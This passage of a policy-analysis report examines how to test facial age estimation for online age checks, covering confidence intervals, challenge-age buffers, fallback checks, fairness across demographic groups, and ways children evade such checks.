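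When some children do get through, testers can calculate a range of plausible rates above and below the observed rate. Five false accepts in 500 tests give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of 500 children would produce five or fewer false accepts only about one time in forty, and five or more would be about as rare if the true rate were 0.3%. With 50 false accepts in 5,000 tests, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Ten times as many tests make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests.

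The tests must also be independent of one another. NIST has added a set of 482 videos containing 434,230 frames, according to its slides. Each video shows a different person, and the frames within it are nearly identical. If the software overestimates one person's age by eight years, it will repeat the mistake in hundreds of frames. The sample size for measuring how many people the software misjudges is therefore 482. A supplier that advertises "a million test images" should say how many people are in them, and how many of those people are 17.

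### What a pass mark has to specify

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 2% on false accepts, and a supplier reports five in 500 tests. The estimated rate is 1%, so a regulator who judged by the estimate alone would comfortably pass the system. A regulator who wanted to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2% would have to fail it, because the upper confidence limit is 2.1%. (This is slightly lower than the 2.3% at the top of the interval because the regulator is concerned only with rates that are too high, so the whole 5% risk of error falls on that side.) The wording "no more than 2%" is consistent with either way of deciding.

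If a regulator judges a system only by its estimated false accept rate, a system that should fail is more likely to pass when the test is small. If the limit is 2%, a system with a true rate of 3% should fail. In a test of 100 children, it passes if it makes two or fewer false accepts, and the chance of that is 42%. In a test of 500, it passes with ten or fewer, and the chance falls to about 12%. A supplier that runs three separate tests of 100 and submits only the best result has an 80% chance of passing.

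Judging by the upper limit has the opposite weakness, because good systems can fail through bad luck. In a test with 500 children, a system can make at most four errors to meet the regulator's 2% limit with 95% confidence. A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass only 44% of the time. With 2,000 children, it could make up to 29 errors and would pass about 98% of the time.

An upper limit is better for judging false accepts because it gives suppliers a reason to test more people, whereas the estimate gives them a reason to test fewer. Recruiting 2,000 17-year-olds is expensive, and a small company may not be able to afford it. A regulator could reduce the cost by arranging shared tests, as NIST does, instead of asking each supplier to find its own volunteers. The estimate may be enough for false rejects, which usually lead to a second check.

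Regulators should choose the age band as carefully as the statistics. ROC's program would meet a 6% limit for under-18s as a group but fail the same limit for 17-year-olds. If the regulator sets a limit for each year of age, the minimum sample size must also apply to each year, not to the whole test.

A usable pass mark for a first check might therefore read: "The supplier must test at least 500 people aged 17, each once on a phone. The 95% upper confidence limit for the share estimated to be at or above the challenge age must be below 5%. The supplier must report every test it has run on this version, and count images that the software could not process." The 5% is only an example, and the whole process, including the fallback check, would need its own limit.

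One program that NIST tested would have passed or failed a 5% limit depending on whether the regulator used the estimate or the top of its range. In May 2024, Incode's program had the lowest false accept rate in NIST's Challenge 25 test, at 4.7%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The estimate was within the limit, but the top of the range, 6.4%, was not. Dermalog's May 2026 program, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 points, would have passed either way, although this result covers only photographs taken in an immigration office and a challenge age of 25.

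## Setting the buffer age

Dermalog's rate of 1.7% depends on a challenge age of 25, seven years above the legal limit. A higher challenge age keeps out more children but inconveniences more young adults, and the operator who sets it decides how to balance the two.

A user whose estimated age is at or above the challenge age is let in without further checks, and anyone with a lower estimate has to pass the fallback check. If the challenge age is 21 and the software estimates that a user is 20, the site asks for the fallback check because the estimate is too close to 18 to rely on, not because it has concluded that the user is a child.

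Ofcom compares this rule to Challenge 25, a policy British shops use for age-restricted goods. Staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID, although the legal age is 18, because they cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by sight. Ofcom had already suggested a challenge age for pornography sites in its December 2023 draft guidance, as Biometric Update's *UK govt tells online porn users to show their faces* reported. A website can measure how far its software misjudges people of each age, so it can calculate a buffer instead of copying the shops' seven years.

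### How wide the buffer has to be

Suppose a program's estimates follow a bell-shaped normal curve centred on the person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2 years. About two thirds of estimates then fall within 2 years of the true age, and about 95% within 4 years.

A typical 17-year-old is 17.5 years old. To pass at a threshold of 18, this child needs an estimate at least half a year too high (0.25 standard deviations), which happens 40% of the time. At a threshold of 21, the estimate has to be at least 3.5 years too high (1.75 standard deviations), which happens 4% of the time. At 25, it has to be at least 7.5 years too high (3.75 standard deviations), and only about one child in 11,000 passes.

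The share of people of true age *a* who pass at challenge age *T* is 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) ÷ σ), where σ is the standard deviation and Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The share of adults of age *a* who fall short is Φ((*T* − *a*) ÷ σ).

| Challenge age | 17.5-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds sent to the fallback | 30-year-olds sent to the fallback |
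|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no buffer) | 40% | 2% | Almost none |
| 21 | 4% | 31% | Almost none |
| 23 | 0.3% | 69% | Almost none |
| 25 | 0.01% | 93% | 0.6% |

A three-year buffer stops 36 more children in every hundred than no buffer, but it also sends 29 more 22-year-olds in every hundred to the fallback. Widening the buffer from three years to seven stops only 4 more children per hundred and sends another 62 22-year-olds per hundred to the fallback. Either change affects few 30-year-olds, so a wide buffer sends a much smaller share of adults to the fallback on a site whose users are mostly middle-aged than on one popular with students.

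An operator can also set the challenge age by first deciding what share of children it is prepared to admit at this stage. Passing no more than 5% of 17.5-year-olds requires a challenge age 1.64 standard deviations above 17.5, which is 20.8. A limit of 1% requires 22.2, and a limit of 0.1% requires 23.7. The gap between 17.5 and the challenge age is proportional to the standard deviation, so software with half the standard deviation could meet the 1% limit with a challenge age of 19.8.

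### Why measured errors have to replace the curve

The normal curve shows how a buffer works, but it is a poor guide to how wide the buffer should be. The Czech and Yoti programs that NIST tested in August 2025 both had mean absolute errors of a little over 3 years. On a normal curve centred on the true age, errors of that size imply a standard deviation of about 4 years, and about 3% of 17.5-year-olds would be estimated at 25 or older. NIST measured 14.8% for the Czech program and 6.7% for the Yoti program. The comparison is rough, but an operator who relied on the curve would have expected far fewer children to pass than did.

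One possible reason is bias. If a program typically overestimates the age of 17-year-olds by two years, the bias uses up two years of the buffer, leaving only the rest to cover random error.

Real errors also often have heavier tails than a normal curve, meaning that very large errors are more common. Suppose the software's estimates for 17.5-year-olds have a standard deviation of 2 years for the 95% who give a clear image, and 6 years for the 5% who are in bad light or at an odd angle. At a challenge age of 21, the poor images raise the overall pass rate only from 4.0% to 5.2%. At 25, they raise it from 0.009% to 0.54%, which is about 60 times as high. The wider the buffer, the more the pass rate depends on a few unusual cases, which a small test can easily miss.

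Testers can avoid assuming any curve by using the estimates for real 17-year-olds. They sort the estimates from highest to lowest and set the challenge age so that only the permitted share reaches it. With 2,000 people aged 17 and a limit of 1%, the challenge age is the 20th-highest estimate. If the regulator wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, the challenge age has to rise to the 12th-highest.

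This works only if the supplier discloses the estimates and the images resemble those from users' own phones. The answer also applies to only one version of one program. If an update makes the software estimate everyone as a year older, a challenge age of 21 will protect children only as well as 20 did before.

### What the fallback check adds

Children the face scan stops can try again at the fallback. Suppose the scan passes 4% of 17.5-year-olds and the fallback wrongly passes 2% of those who reach it, perhaps because they use an older brother's driving licence. The whole process then admits 4% + (96% × 2%), or about 5.9%. A site aiming for 5% that tested only the face scan would wrongly conclude that it had met its target.

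| Challenge age | Face scan alone | With a fallback that is wrong 2% of the time | With a fallback that is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| 21 | 4% | 5.9% | 13.6% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

A weak fallback can cancel the benefit of a wide buffer. The site with a challenge age of 25 and a fallback that wrongly passes 10% of children admits more children than the site with a challenge age of 21 and a fallback that wrongly passes 2%, although the first site sends three times as many 22-year-olds to show a document. However wide the buffer, the process can hardly admit a smaller share of children than its fallback does. At a challenge age of 25, almost every child who gets in does so through the fallback, so an assessor should spend most of the testing budget on it.

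These figures are for the case where every child who fails the scan tries the fallback. If half of them gave up, the 5.9% would fall to about 5.0%. Testers should count how many children continue, because some who would try a second selfie may give up if the fallback requires a passport.

The fallback also needs to use different evidence from the first check. A second scan with the same software gives a child another chance to be overestimated, and it does little for an adult whose age the software consistently underestimates. When Ofcom asked services how users could appeal a result, 15 offered at least one other method, but two only let users retry the same one.

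Published data are not enough to do this calculation for real services. In Ofcom's sample, facial age estimation found 58% of users to be 18 or over, or above the challenge age where there was one. The other 42% had to pass another check to get in, and Ofcom could not determine how many did. A regulator could fill this gap by requiring services to report how many users start, pass, fail and abandon each stage. It would still need tests with people of known age to learn how many of those who pass are children.

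### What services have chosen

Just under two thirds of the services in Ofcom's sample that used face scans had set a challenge age. The most common was 21, and the range was 20 to 25. Most of the services without one were not pornography services. All but two of the pornography services with face scans applied a challenge age throughout, while Ofcom's totals imply that at least eight of the 13 social media and dating services had none. Ofcom says that dating services have begun to add challenge ages since it raised the problem.

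The two exceptions among the pornography services each used several suppliers, one of which applied no challenge age. One service called that supplier's product a "no threshold model". The other said its supplier used "a multi-layer AI model to determine age" and returned a yes or no on whether the user met the age required by local law.

A program that answers only yes or no still has a cutoff, but the supplier sets it inside the program, where the site cannot see or change it. Ofcom called the lack of a challenge age "concerning" and said that services are responsible for configuring any software they buy. Where a challenge age is not technically feasible, Ofcom expects the service to demonstrate another mechanism that reduces false accepts equally well. A tester could check such a claim by running the yes-or-no program and a program with a known challenge age on the same 17-year-olds and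 young adults, then comparing how often each program wrongly accepts the 17-year-olds and wrongly rejects the adults.

Ofcom does not prescribe a particular challenge age. Yoti, which sells facial age estimation, objected when the guidance appeared and wanted more specific thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites*. The complaint has some merit, given the range of 20 to 25. If two sites used the same software and its age estimates had a standard deviation of 2 years, a site with a challenge age of 20 would pass 11% of 17.5-year-olds, while one with a challenge age of 25 would pass almost none.

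A single national challenge age would not make sites equally safe, though, because their software differs in accuracy. A site with a challenge age of 20 and software with a standard deviation of 1 year would pass only 0.6% of 17.5-year-olds, compared with 4% at a site that used the weaker software and a challenge age of 21. The regulator would do better to limit the share of 17-year-olds who may get through and let each site work out the challenge age that meets the limit. Suppliers would then have a reason to improve their software, since greater accuracy would let their customers send fewer adults to the fallback. Until regulators set such a limit, a minimum challenge age would at least rule out services with no buffer.

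### Why a limit of 16 is harder

Ofcom had to apply the same reasoning to a lower age when the government announced its social media ban for under-16s. In June 2026, Griffiths called checks at 16 "technically feasible" but said Ofcom needed to know more about "the availability of identity and age attributes at 16", according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom seeks clarity, resources on social media age regulation*. *The UK social media ban for children*, by the law firm CMS, lists accuracy at the age boundary among the points Ofcom still had to assess.

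Ofcom published its assessment on 29 October 2026. It judged methods by the same four criteria as for age checks at 18 but accepted four methods instead of seven, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). Users over 18 may still use the other three methods (credit card, mobile network and email checks), as Jackson notes, and platforms may exempt some existing users whose age they already reliably know. The shorter list therefore mainly affects 16- and 17-year-olds.

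Ofcom recommends a challenge age for face scans at 16 too. It expects official ID to be a "backstop" for other methods, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Social Media Ban May Lock Out More Than 100,000 Teens* (2026).

Suppose a platform with an age limit of 16 keeps a three-year buffer, which gives a challenge age of 19, and the standard deviation is again 2 years. A 15.5-year-old passes 4% of the time, just as a 17.5-year-old does at a challenge age of 21. But the platform sends 89% of 16.5-year-olds and 77% of 17.5-year-olds to the fallback. Among people old enough to pass, those who have just reached the limit are always the most likely to be sent there. People who have just turned 16 have fewer ways to prove their age than people who have just turned 18, who can take out a credit card and have had more time to get a driving licence.

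About 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence. That is roughly 9% of the approximately 1.6 million people that age, compared with 6% of everyone aged 16 or over. (Stanciuc applies the 6% to 16- and 17-year-olds, which would give fewer than 100,000.) If all 150,000 tried to join a platform with a challenge age of 19, and the software sent them to the fallback at the same rate as other teenagers, about 125,000 would have to use it. A platform whose only fallback was a passport or driving licence would refuse these people, even though they are legally entitled to use it.

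Bank checks could reduce that number, since about 90% of 16- and 17-year-olds have an account. If having an account were unrelated to having ID, only about 15,000 teenagers would lack both. The true figure is probably higher, because families who struggle to get ID may also struggle to open an account. Stanciuc reports that all four methods need some form of photo ID, and Ofcom says that people without any "will likely need to take steps to obtain one". Bank checks will help more if banks and platforms accept accounts that parents opened for their children years earlier.

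The software may also need a wider buffer at this age. Orrick's *The UK's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an analysis of trial data in which false positive rates for age groups under 16 ranged from 25% to 73%. Random scatter around the true age cannot produce a rate above 50% for children below the threshold, so in the worst cases the software must have overestimated most of the children's ages. A platform would have to add that bias to its buffer, but each extra year would send more 16- and 17-year-olds to a check that some cannot pass.

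VPNLab.io reports that Ofcom sees age inference as a way to find under-16s who have already got past the sign-up check, not as a solution to this problem at sign-up. Used this way, inference could let a platform accept a slightly narrower buffer if the platform can show how many of those children it finds and how quickly.

### The case against a wide buffer

A wider buffer excludes more people who are old enough. If 10% of those sent to the fallback have no suitable document or give up, a site with a challenge age of 21 turns away about 3% of its 22-year-olds, and a site with a challenge age of 25 turns away about 9%. For 1,000 children aged 17.5 and 1,000 adults aged 22, with a fallback that wrongly passes 2% of children, moving from 21 to 25 keeps out 39 more children, but it also makes 625 more adults prove their age again and turns away 62 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends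 on how harmful the material is and how much the adults lose. A regulator might reasonably accept this trade-off for pornography and reject it for a service that people use to talk to their friends.

The buffer also raises a privacy objection, because it moves people from a check that does not identify them to one that usually does. A shop assistant looks at a driving licence and hands it back, but a website, or a company working for it, receives a copy. Jackson points to a breach at Discord, a chat service, that exposed the government ID data of UK users. In an Ofcom survey, people who had viewed online pornography were more comfortable with age estimation than with age verification, and eight in ten said they would be uncomfortable using a credit card to prove their age to view it.

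Digital identity services could avoid some of the privacy loss, because the site never receives the user's identity document. They accounted for only 2% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample. One provider withdrew the option after a week because the process was long and users were abandoning it.

Each fallback check also costs money. Ofcom found that the direct costs of age assurance were not prohibitively high, so for most services the price of a second check is a weak argument against a buffer. Losing users can cost more. Many pornography sites saw traffic fall sharply after they introduced age checks, which hurt those that depend on advertising. Ofcom's figures do not separate the loss of adults who would not complete a fallback from the loss of adults who refused any check or the loss of children.

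These objections are strongest where the operator is using a wide buffer to make up for inaccurate software. With the challenge age still at 21 and the same 2% fallback, reducing the standard deviation from 2 years to 1.5 would cut the share of 17.5-year-olds who get in from 5.9% to 3.0%, and the share of 22-year-olds sent to the fallback from 31% to 25%. Raising the challenge age to 25 instead would let in slightly fewer 17.5-year-olds (2.0%) but send 93% of 22-year-olds to the fallback. An operator that proposes a very wide buffer should therefore have to show that it could not get a similar result with more accurate software.

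## Testing for unequal error rates between groups

A buffer that is wide enough for the whole population may be too narrow for some groups. If the software overestimates girls' ages more than boys', a challenge age of 21 protects girls less well, even though the site applies the same rule to everyone. An assessor therefore needs separate error rates for each group and a limit on the difference between them.

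### How one threshold gives different results

Suppose a site uses a challenge age of 21, and for most people the software's age estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The table compares this baseline group with three others. On average, the software overestimates ages by a year in one group and underestimates them by a year in another. In the last group, its estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 3 years.

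| Group | 17.5-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds sent to the fallback | 25-year-olds sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4% | 31% | 2% |
| Estimated a year too old | 11% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Estimated a year too young | 1% | 50% | 7% |
| More scattered estimates | 12% | 37% | 9% |

Overestimating a group's ages by a year has the same effect as lowering the challenge age from 21 to 20 for that group. More than two and a half times as many of its 17.5-year-olds pass, and its adults are challenged less often than adults in other groups. Underestimating a group's ages has the opposite effect, so fewer of its children pass and more of its adults are challenged. If a group's estimates are more scattered, more of its children pass and more of its adults above the challenge age are challenged.

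The two kinds of error also harm different people. Overestimating a group's ages harms children, who see material they should not and are unlikely to complain, while underestimating them harms adults. FIPR (2026), a British think tank on internet policy, argues that a system that underestimates the ages of women or people from ethnic minorities makes it harder for them to access social media, and so excludes already marginalised people from democratic life.

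An assessor can separate bias from scatter by averaging the signed errors, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Hanaoka and colleagues publish this average for each program by sex and region of birth.

### Competing definitions of fairness

There are at least five ways to test whether a check treats groups equally. The table applies each to the baseline group and to the group whose ages the check overestimates by a year. The limits are illustrative.

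| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false accepts | The same share of 17-year-olds passes in each group | Fails: 4% and 11% |
| Equal false rejects | The check stops the same share of adults in each group | Fails: 31% and 16% of 22-year-olds |
| Outcome error parity | Errors are of similar size in each group | Passes if the average error may differ by a fifth: 1.6 and 1.8 years |
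| Maximum ratio | The highest false accept rate is at most 1.25 times the lowest | Fails: 2.6 times |
| Floor | No more than 5% of 17-year-olds pass in any group | Fails: 11% in one group |

"Outcome error parity" is the least settled of these terms. IEEE 2089.1 sets a 1% limit for it but does not make clear what the 1% is a percentage of, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), the Australian trial's volume on age estimation. If the limit means a difference of one percentage point in false accept rates, groups with rates of 4% and 5% would meet it. If it means a relative difference of 1%, and one group's rate were 4%, another's could be no higher than 4.04%. The IEEE team told the testers that it would address the problem in a correction to the standard.

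The testers used the four-fifths rule instead. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission devised it for hiring, and treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The Australian testers applied the rule to the size of the errors, and accepted any group whose mean absolute error was between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average across groups. In the example above, the two groups' ratios are 0.94 and 1.06, so both pass easily, although children in one group get through 2.6 times as often as children in the other.

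When a tester applies the rule to decisions, the result depends on whether the tester counts children correctly stopped or children wrongly admitted. The check correctly stops 96% of 17.5-year-olds in the baseline group and 89% in the overestimated group, a ratio of 0.93, which passes. The shares of the same children wrongly admitted are 4% and 11%, a ratio of 0.38, which fails badly.

It can also be impossible to equalize both false accepts and false rejects between groups. To reduce false accepts to 4% of 17.5-year-olds in the group with scattered estimates, a site would have to set that group's challenge age at 22.75. The site would then send 60% of the group's 22-year-olds to the fallback, compared with 31% in the baseline group. No threshold makes both rates match, because the software is less accurate for the group with scattered estimates.

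Equal error rates can also conflict with low ones. NIST measures the variation between regions with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which is zero when every group has the same rate. In NIST's August 2025 results for 17-year-old boys, a program from Hangzhuo AIlu had one of the most equal scores, 0.15, but wrongly classified between 34% and 68% of the boys as 25 or older, depending on the region. Idemia's newer program had the least equal score, 0.75, but its error rates ranged from zero to 3%. A regulator that compared the two on equality alone would choose Hangzhuo AIlu's program, which lets through at least a third of the boys in every region.

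For false accepts, a floor is therefore the most useful main test. It protects children in the worst-served group, and a supplier cannot meet it by making results worse for everyone else. But it allows large gaps between groups below the limit, such as 0.1% in one group and 4.9% in another. Requiring suppliers to publish the rate for every group would at least let regulators and customers see those gaps.

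### NIST results by sex and region of birth

NIST's 12 groups combine sex with six regions of birth, which NIST uses as a proxy for ethnicity. It does not try to measure skin tone from its photographs, partly because age software is likely to respond to many other features of a face. The table gives NIST's August 2025 results for four programs in three of the regions. Each figure is the share of 17-year-olds whom the software estimated to be 25 or older.

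| Program | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, newer version | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Innovatrics, newer version | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Dermalog, newer version | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
| Neurotechnology, older version | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

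A regulator needs these figures because an average can hide a high rate in one group. The Innovatrics program averages 4.8% across all 12 groups, which would meet a 5% limit on the average, but its rate for girls born in East Africa is 17%, plus or minus 4 percentage points.

Among 14-to-17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 programs wrongly estimated a larger share of girls than boys to be 25 or older. Yoti's newest program in the August 2025 results made this error for 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys. Some of the gap may come from the mix of ages in each group, which NIST did not balance, but the results for 17-year-olds alone show the same general pattern. By region, boys born in West Africa had the highest error rate with 23 of the programs, but the worst-served group differs between Dermalog's program and Neurotechnology's. A regulator therefore has to look at results for the program a site uses,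 rather than rely on general knowledge about the technology, to work out which group to protect.

The evidence on adults is more mixed. In its 2014 evaluation, NIST found that software estimated men's ages more accurately than women's and tended to underestimate adult women's ages, the error FIPR worries about. But Biometric Update reported that a program from Entrust wrongly stopped 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men in the May 2026 results. Overestimating female ages would produce that result and also let more girls through.

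The regions are a crude proxy for ethnicity. The "West Africa" group covers eight countries, from Senegal to Nigeria (NIST, 2026), and Nigeria alone has many ethnic groups. None of the six regions includes the Caribbean, the Middle East or Australia, so regulators need other data for people with roots in those places.

### Whether the gaps have narrowed

Average errors have become more even between groups. *FATE*, a set of conference slides (Hanaoka, April 2025), gave mean absolute errors ranging from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. A year later, Biometric Update reported that disparities were falling among the newest programs. Innovatrics had brought its mean absolute error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, and Cognitec had reduced its error for East African women.

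The results for false accepts are less consistent. Neurotechnology's second program cut the rate for 17-year-old boys born in West Africa from 84% to 10%, while the rate for boys born in East Asia stayed at about 37%. Between Dermalog's first and second programs, the rate for 14-to-17-year-old boys fell from 5.1% to 3.4%, but the rate for girls rose from 11.2% to 16.7%.

With ROC's programs, whether the gap between girls and boys narrowed depends on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. The pass rate for girls aged 14 to 17 fell from 7.3% to 4.0%, and the rate for boys fell from 4.1% to 1.3%. The difference narrowed from 3.2 percentage points to 2.7, but girls went from being 1.8 times as likely as boys to pass to about 3 times as likely. Both groups are better protected than before, which is a good reason to pay more attention to the rates than to the ratio.

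### The dispute over the Australian trial

*Part A*, the main report of the Age Assurance Technology Trial, concluded that systems performed "broadly consistently across demographic groups, including Indigenous populations". For age estimation, the evidence came mainly from a comparison by skin tone. The testers classified volunteers by the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and combined the types into three groups.

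| Skin type | Tests | Mean absolute error | Ratio to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (lightest) | 10,665 | 2.55 years | 0.94 |
| 3–4 | 10,107 | 2.60 years | 0.96 |
| 5–6 (darkest) | 2,268 | 3.01 years | 1.11 |

All three ratios are between 0.80 and 1.25, so the Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that there was no significant evidence of systematic disparity. But measuring each group against an average that includes it makes the gap between groups look smaller. The average error was 18% larger for the darkest skin types than for the lightest. The testers suggested that false accepts by skin tone might also be worth examining.

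The testers' detailed findings were also less reassuring than the headline. Some systems were less accurate for non-Caucasian users and for female users near the age limits. The testers found no statistically significant evidence of worse results for First Nations users, but acknowledged that their samples of such groups were "inadequate". Dawn's *Australian report raises concerns over age-verification software ahead of teen social ban* (2025) reported that the government's publication had described inaccuracy for some groups as "unacceptable".

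The Guardian then analysed the trial's public data by ethnic background instead of skin tone. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*, it found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or South-East Asian background, so young people from these groups were more likely to pass as over the limit and older people were more likely to be refused. The newspaper also noted that the testers had recorded ethnic background but had not published accuracy by it.

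Tony Allen, the trial's project director, replied that the testers had helped the journalists understand the data and had not reported everything that could be derived from it, which explains why the breakdown was missing. He welcomed the analysis, did not dispute its result, and said the data had been released partly to encourage such work. A spokesperson for Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the social media age limit, said the tools needed further training to deal better with the country's range of ethnicities.

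Both sets of figures can be correct. People with similar skin tones can have very different backgrounds, so a group defined by skin tone can have a normal average error even if the software does badly with some of its members. But the trial's evidence supports only the conclusion that average errors did not differ greatly by skin tone, which is narrower than the conclusion in its main report. Biometric Update suggested turning to bodies such as NIST for answers about bias, but NIST's six regions leave out Indigenous Australians.

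### How many people a comparison needs

"No statistically significant difference" means little unless the test was large enough to find one. Statisticians describe this ability as power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. A common target is 80%, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

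n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates, 1.96 is the value on the normal curve for the 5% risk, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. To tell a false accept rate of 2% from one of 4%, a tester needs 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 people of the relevant age in each group. With 300 in each, the test would miss the difference about 70% of the time, even though one group's children are twice as likely to get through. Larger gaps are easier to find. About 240 people per group are enough to tell 4% from 11%.

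Recruiting enough volunteers from small minorities is difficult. If a group makes up 4% of the population, a tester recruiting 17-year-olds at random would need 28,500 to find 1,140 from that group. The tester instead has to pay to seek out members of the group.

Comparing many groups risks finding differences that don't exist. Twelve groups make 66 possible pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, about three pairs would appear to differ even if the software's error rates were the same for every group. Testers should therefore decide which comparisons matter before they see the results.

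A floor avoids much of this trouble because it compares each group with a limit rather than with another group. Suppose that 6 of 300 children pass in one group and 12 of 300 in another. The difference is not statistically significant, so a supplier could report that it found no evidence of bias. Yet the 95% upper confidence limits are about 3.9% and 6.4%. If the regulator requires the upper limit to be below 5% in every group, the supplier fails and has to improve the software or test more people. A small sample would help the supplier if the regulator only looked for significant differences, because real differences would be harder to detect.

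### What services know about their own checks

Few services appear to have evidence of how their accuracy varies between demographic groups. In its July 2026 report, Ofcom found that most of the 32 services recognised the need to assess performance across these groups, and 16 referred to demographic testing. Only two gave Ofcom accuracy figures broken down by characteristics such as gender, skin tone or age band.

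Several services relied on their suppliers' tests without seeing the underlying data or knowing how the suppliers chose their samples. Ofcom said it was concerned about this because such tests may not represent a service's UK users. A supplier may have tested thousands of faces but included very few 17-year-olds from a particular minority, and a service that sees only a summary of the results cannot tell.

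Where services did find variation, they generally told Ofcom that the differences were modest and did not materially affect overall performance. That is a weak defence, because a high error rate in a small group barely changes the overall rate. If 5% of the children who try to enter belong to a group with a false accept rate of 11%, and the rate for the other children is 4%, the overall rate is only 4.35%.

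A regulator could ask each service for a table from its supplier showing, for each group, the number of 17-year-olds tested, the number who passed at the service's own challenge age, and the upper confidence limit on the pass rate. The challenge age matters because a gap between groups measured at 25 may be much larger or smaller at 21.

### Remedies and their costs

More representative training data is the most direct remedy, since it can reduce both bias and scatter. Suppliers in the Australian trial described collecting photographs with consent from under-represented communities and generating synthetic faces to fill gaps. Photographs of children are hard to obtain because a parent has to agree. Better data cannot fully make up for a poor image, and the testers noted that darker skin reflects less light, which leaves the software less detail. Prompting users to find better light would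 help. Suppliers should repeat the group tests after every update because a new version can be worse for some people, as Dermalog's results show.

A wider buffer immediately protects children in the worst-served group. For the group estimated a year too old, raising the challenge age from 21 to 22 brings the share of 17.5-year-olds who pass back down from 11% to 4%. But the site has to apply the change to everybody, so the share of 22-year-olds sent to the fallback in the baseline group rises from 31% to 50%. The ratio between the groups' false accept rates also gets worse, because the baseline group's rate falls even faster, to about 1%. NIST's results for an early program from the Czech Technical University showed the same pattern when the challenge age was raised from 25 to 28. The false accept rate fell from 10.0% to 2.5% for girls aged 14 to 17 and from 3.9% to 0.6% for boys, so the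 ratio of the girls' rate to the boys' rose from 2.6 to about 4. A regulator that set a maximum ratio would judge this a worse result, although fewer children of either sex passed.

Separate thresholds would avoid burdening everyone. If the site used a challenge age of 22 only for the overestimated group, both of that group's error rates would match the baseline. This works for bias but not for scatter, and it raises serious legal problems. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a service that asks a woman for ID when it would admit a man with the same estimated age is probably discriminating directly by sex, even if its intentions are good. A single threshold that happens to affect women more is at most indirect discrimination, which a service can defend as a proportionate way of protecting children. Separate thresholds could therefore be harder to justify than the unequal error rates they are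 meant to correct. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, although it does not cover age checks.

Separate thresholds would also require the site to know which group each user belongs to. If the site asked users, children would soon learn which answer gave them the lower threshold. If it used software to infer ethnicity from the face, it would add another source of error and process especially sensitive data in a check whose main attraction is that it does not identify anyone.

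A good fallback corrects false rejects without any of these difficulties, if people in every group can use it. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part C*, on age verification, found that those systems also performed broadly consistently across groups. That doesn't help people without documents, and the trial's volume on age estimation notes that First Nations people and newly arrived migrants are less likely to have official ID. A group that is less likely to have ID can also be sent to the fallback more often, which multiplies the disadvantage. Suppose the software sends 31% of 22-year-olds in one group to the fallback, and 5% of those sent have no ID. In another group, it sends 50%, and 20% of those sent have none. The site would refuse about 1.5% of the first group and 10% of the second. Offering several fallback methods reduces this problem, and only five of the services in Ofcom's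 sample offered a single method of checking age.

Appeals can help people whom the fallback fails, and they help a service learn where its check goes wrong. Eight services told Ofcom that they used appeals or complaints in this way. If one group wins far more appeals than its share of users would suggest, the service should investigate. However, it may not know its users' ethnicity, and some people will give up instead of appealing. The service still needs to test for false accepts, because a 16-year-old whom the software takes for 25 has no reason to report the mistake.

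## Measuring circumvention

Tests of accuracy and fairness use cooperative volunteers, so an assessor has to measure circumvention separately, and needs more than one figure for it.

### Four kinds of evasion

Spoofing means deceiving the check, for example by holding a photograph of an adult up to the camera. Bypassing means avoiding the check on the same site, usually by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. A child can also ask an adult to complete the check, in which case the result is accurate but describes the adult rather than the child. Or the child can move to a site without a check.

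Published figures often combine different ways of getting around age checks. In a footnote to its 2026 report, Ofcom limits "circumvention" to spoofing and counts VPN use and moving to another site as bypassing, but the report's glossary counts VPN use and borrowed credentials as circumvention.

| Kind of evasion | Numerator | Denominator | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Children who get in by deceiving the check | Children who try to deceive it | Trials with photographs, recordings, masks and false documents |
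| VPN bypass | UK children who reach the site's restricted material through a foreign connection | UK children who try to reach it | Monitoring software on volunteers' devices |
| An adult's help | Children using access that an adult obtained | All users whom the site has cleared as adults | Unannounced repeat checks on a random sample |
| Migration | Children who find the material on a site with no check | Children who look for it anywhere | Monitoring software, plus a list of which sites have checks |

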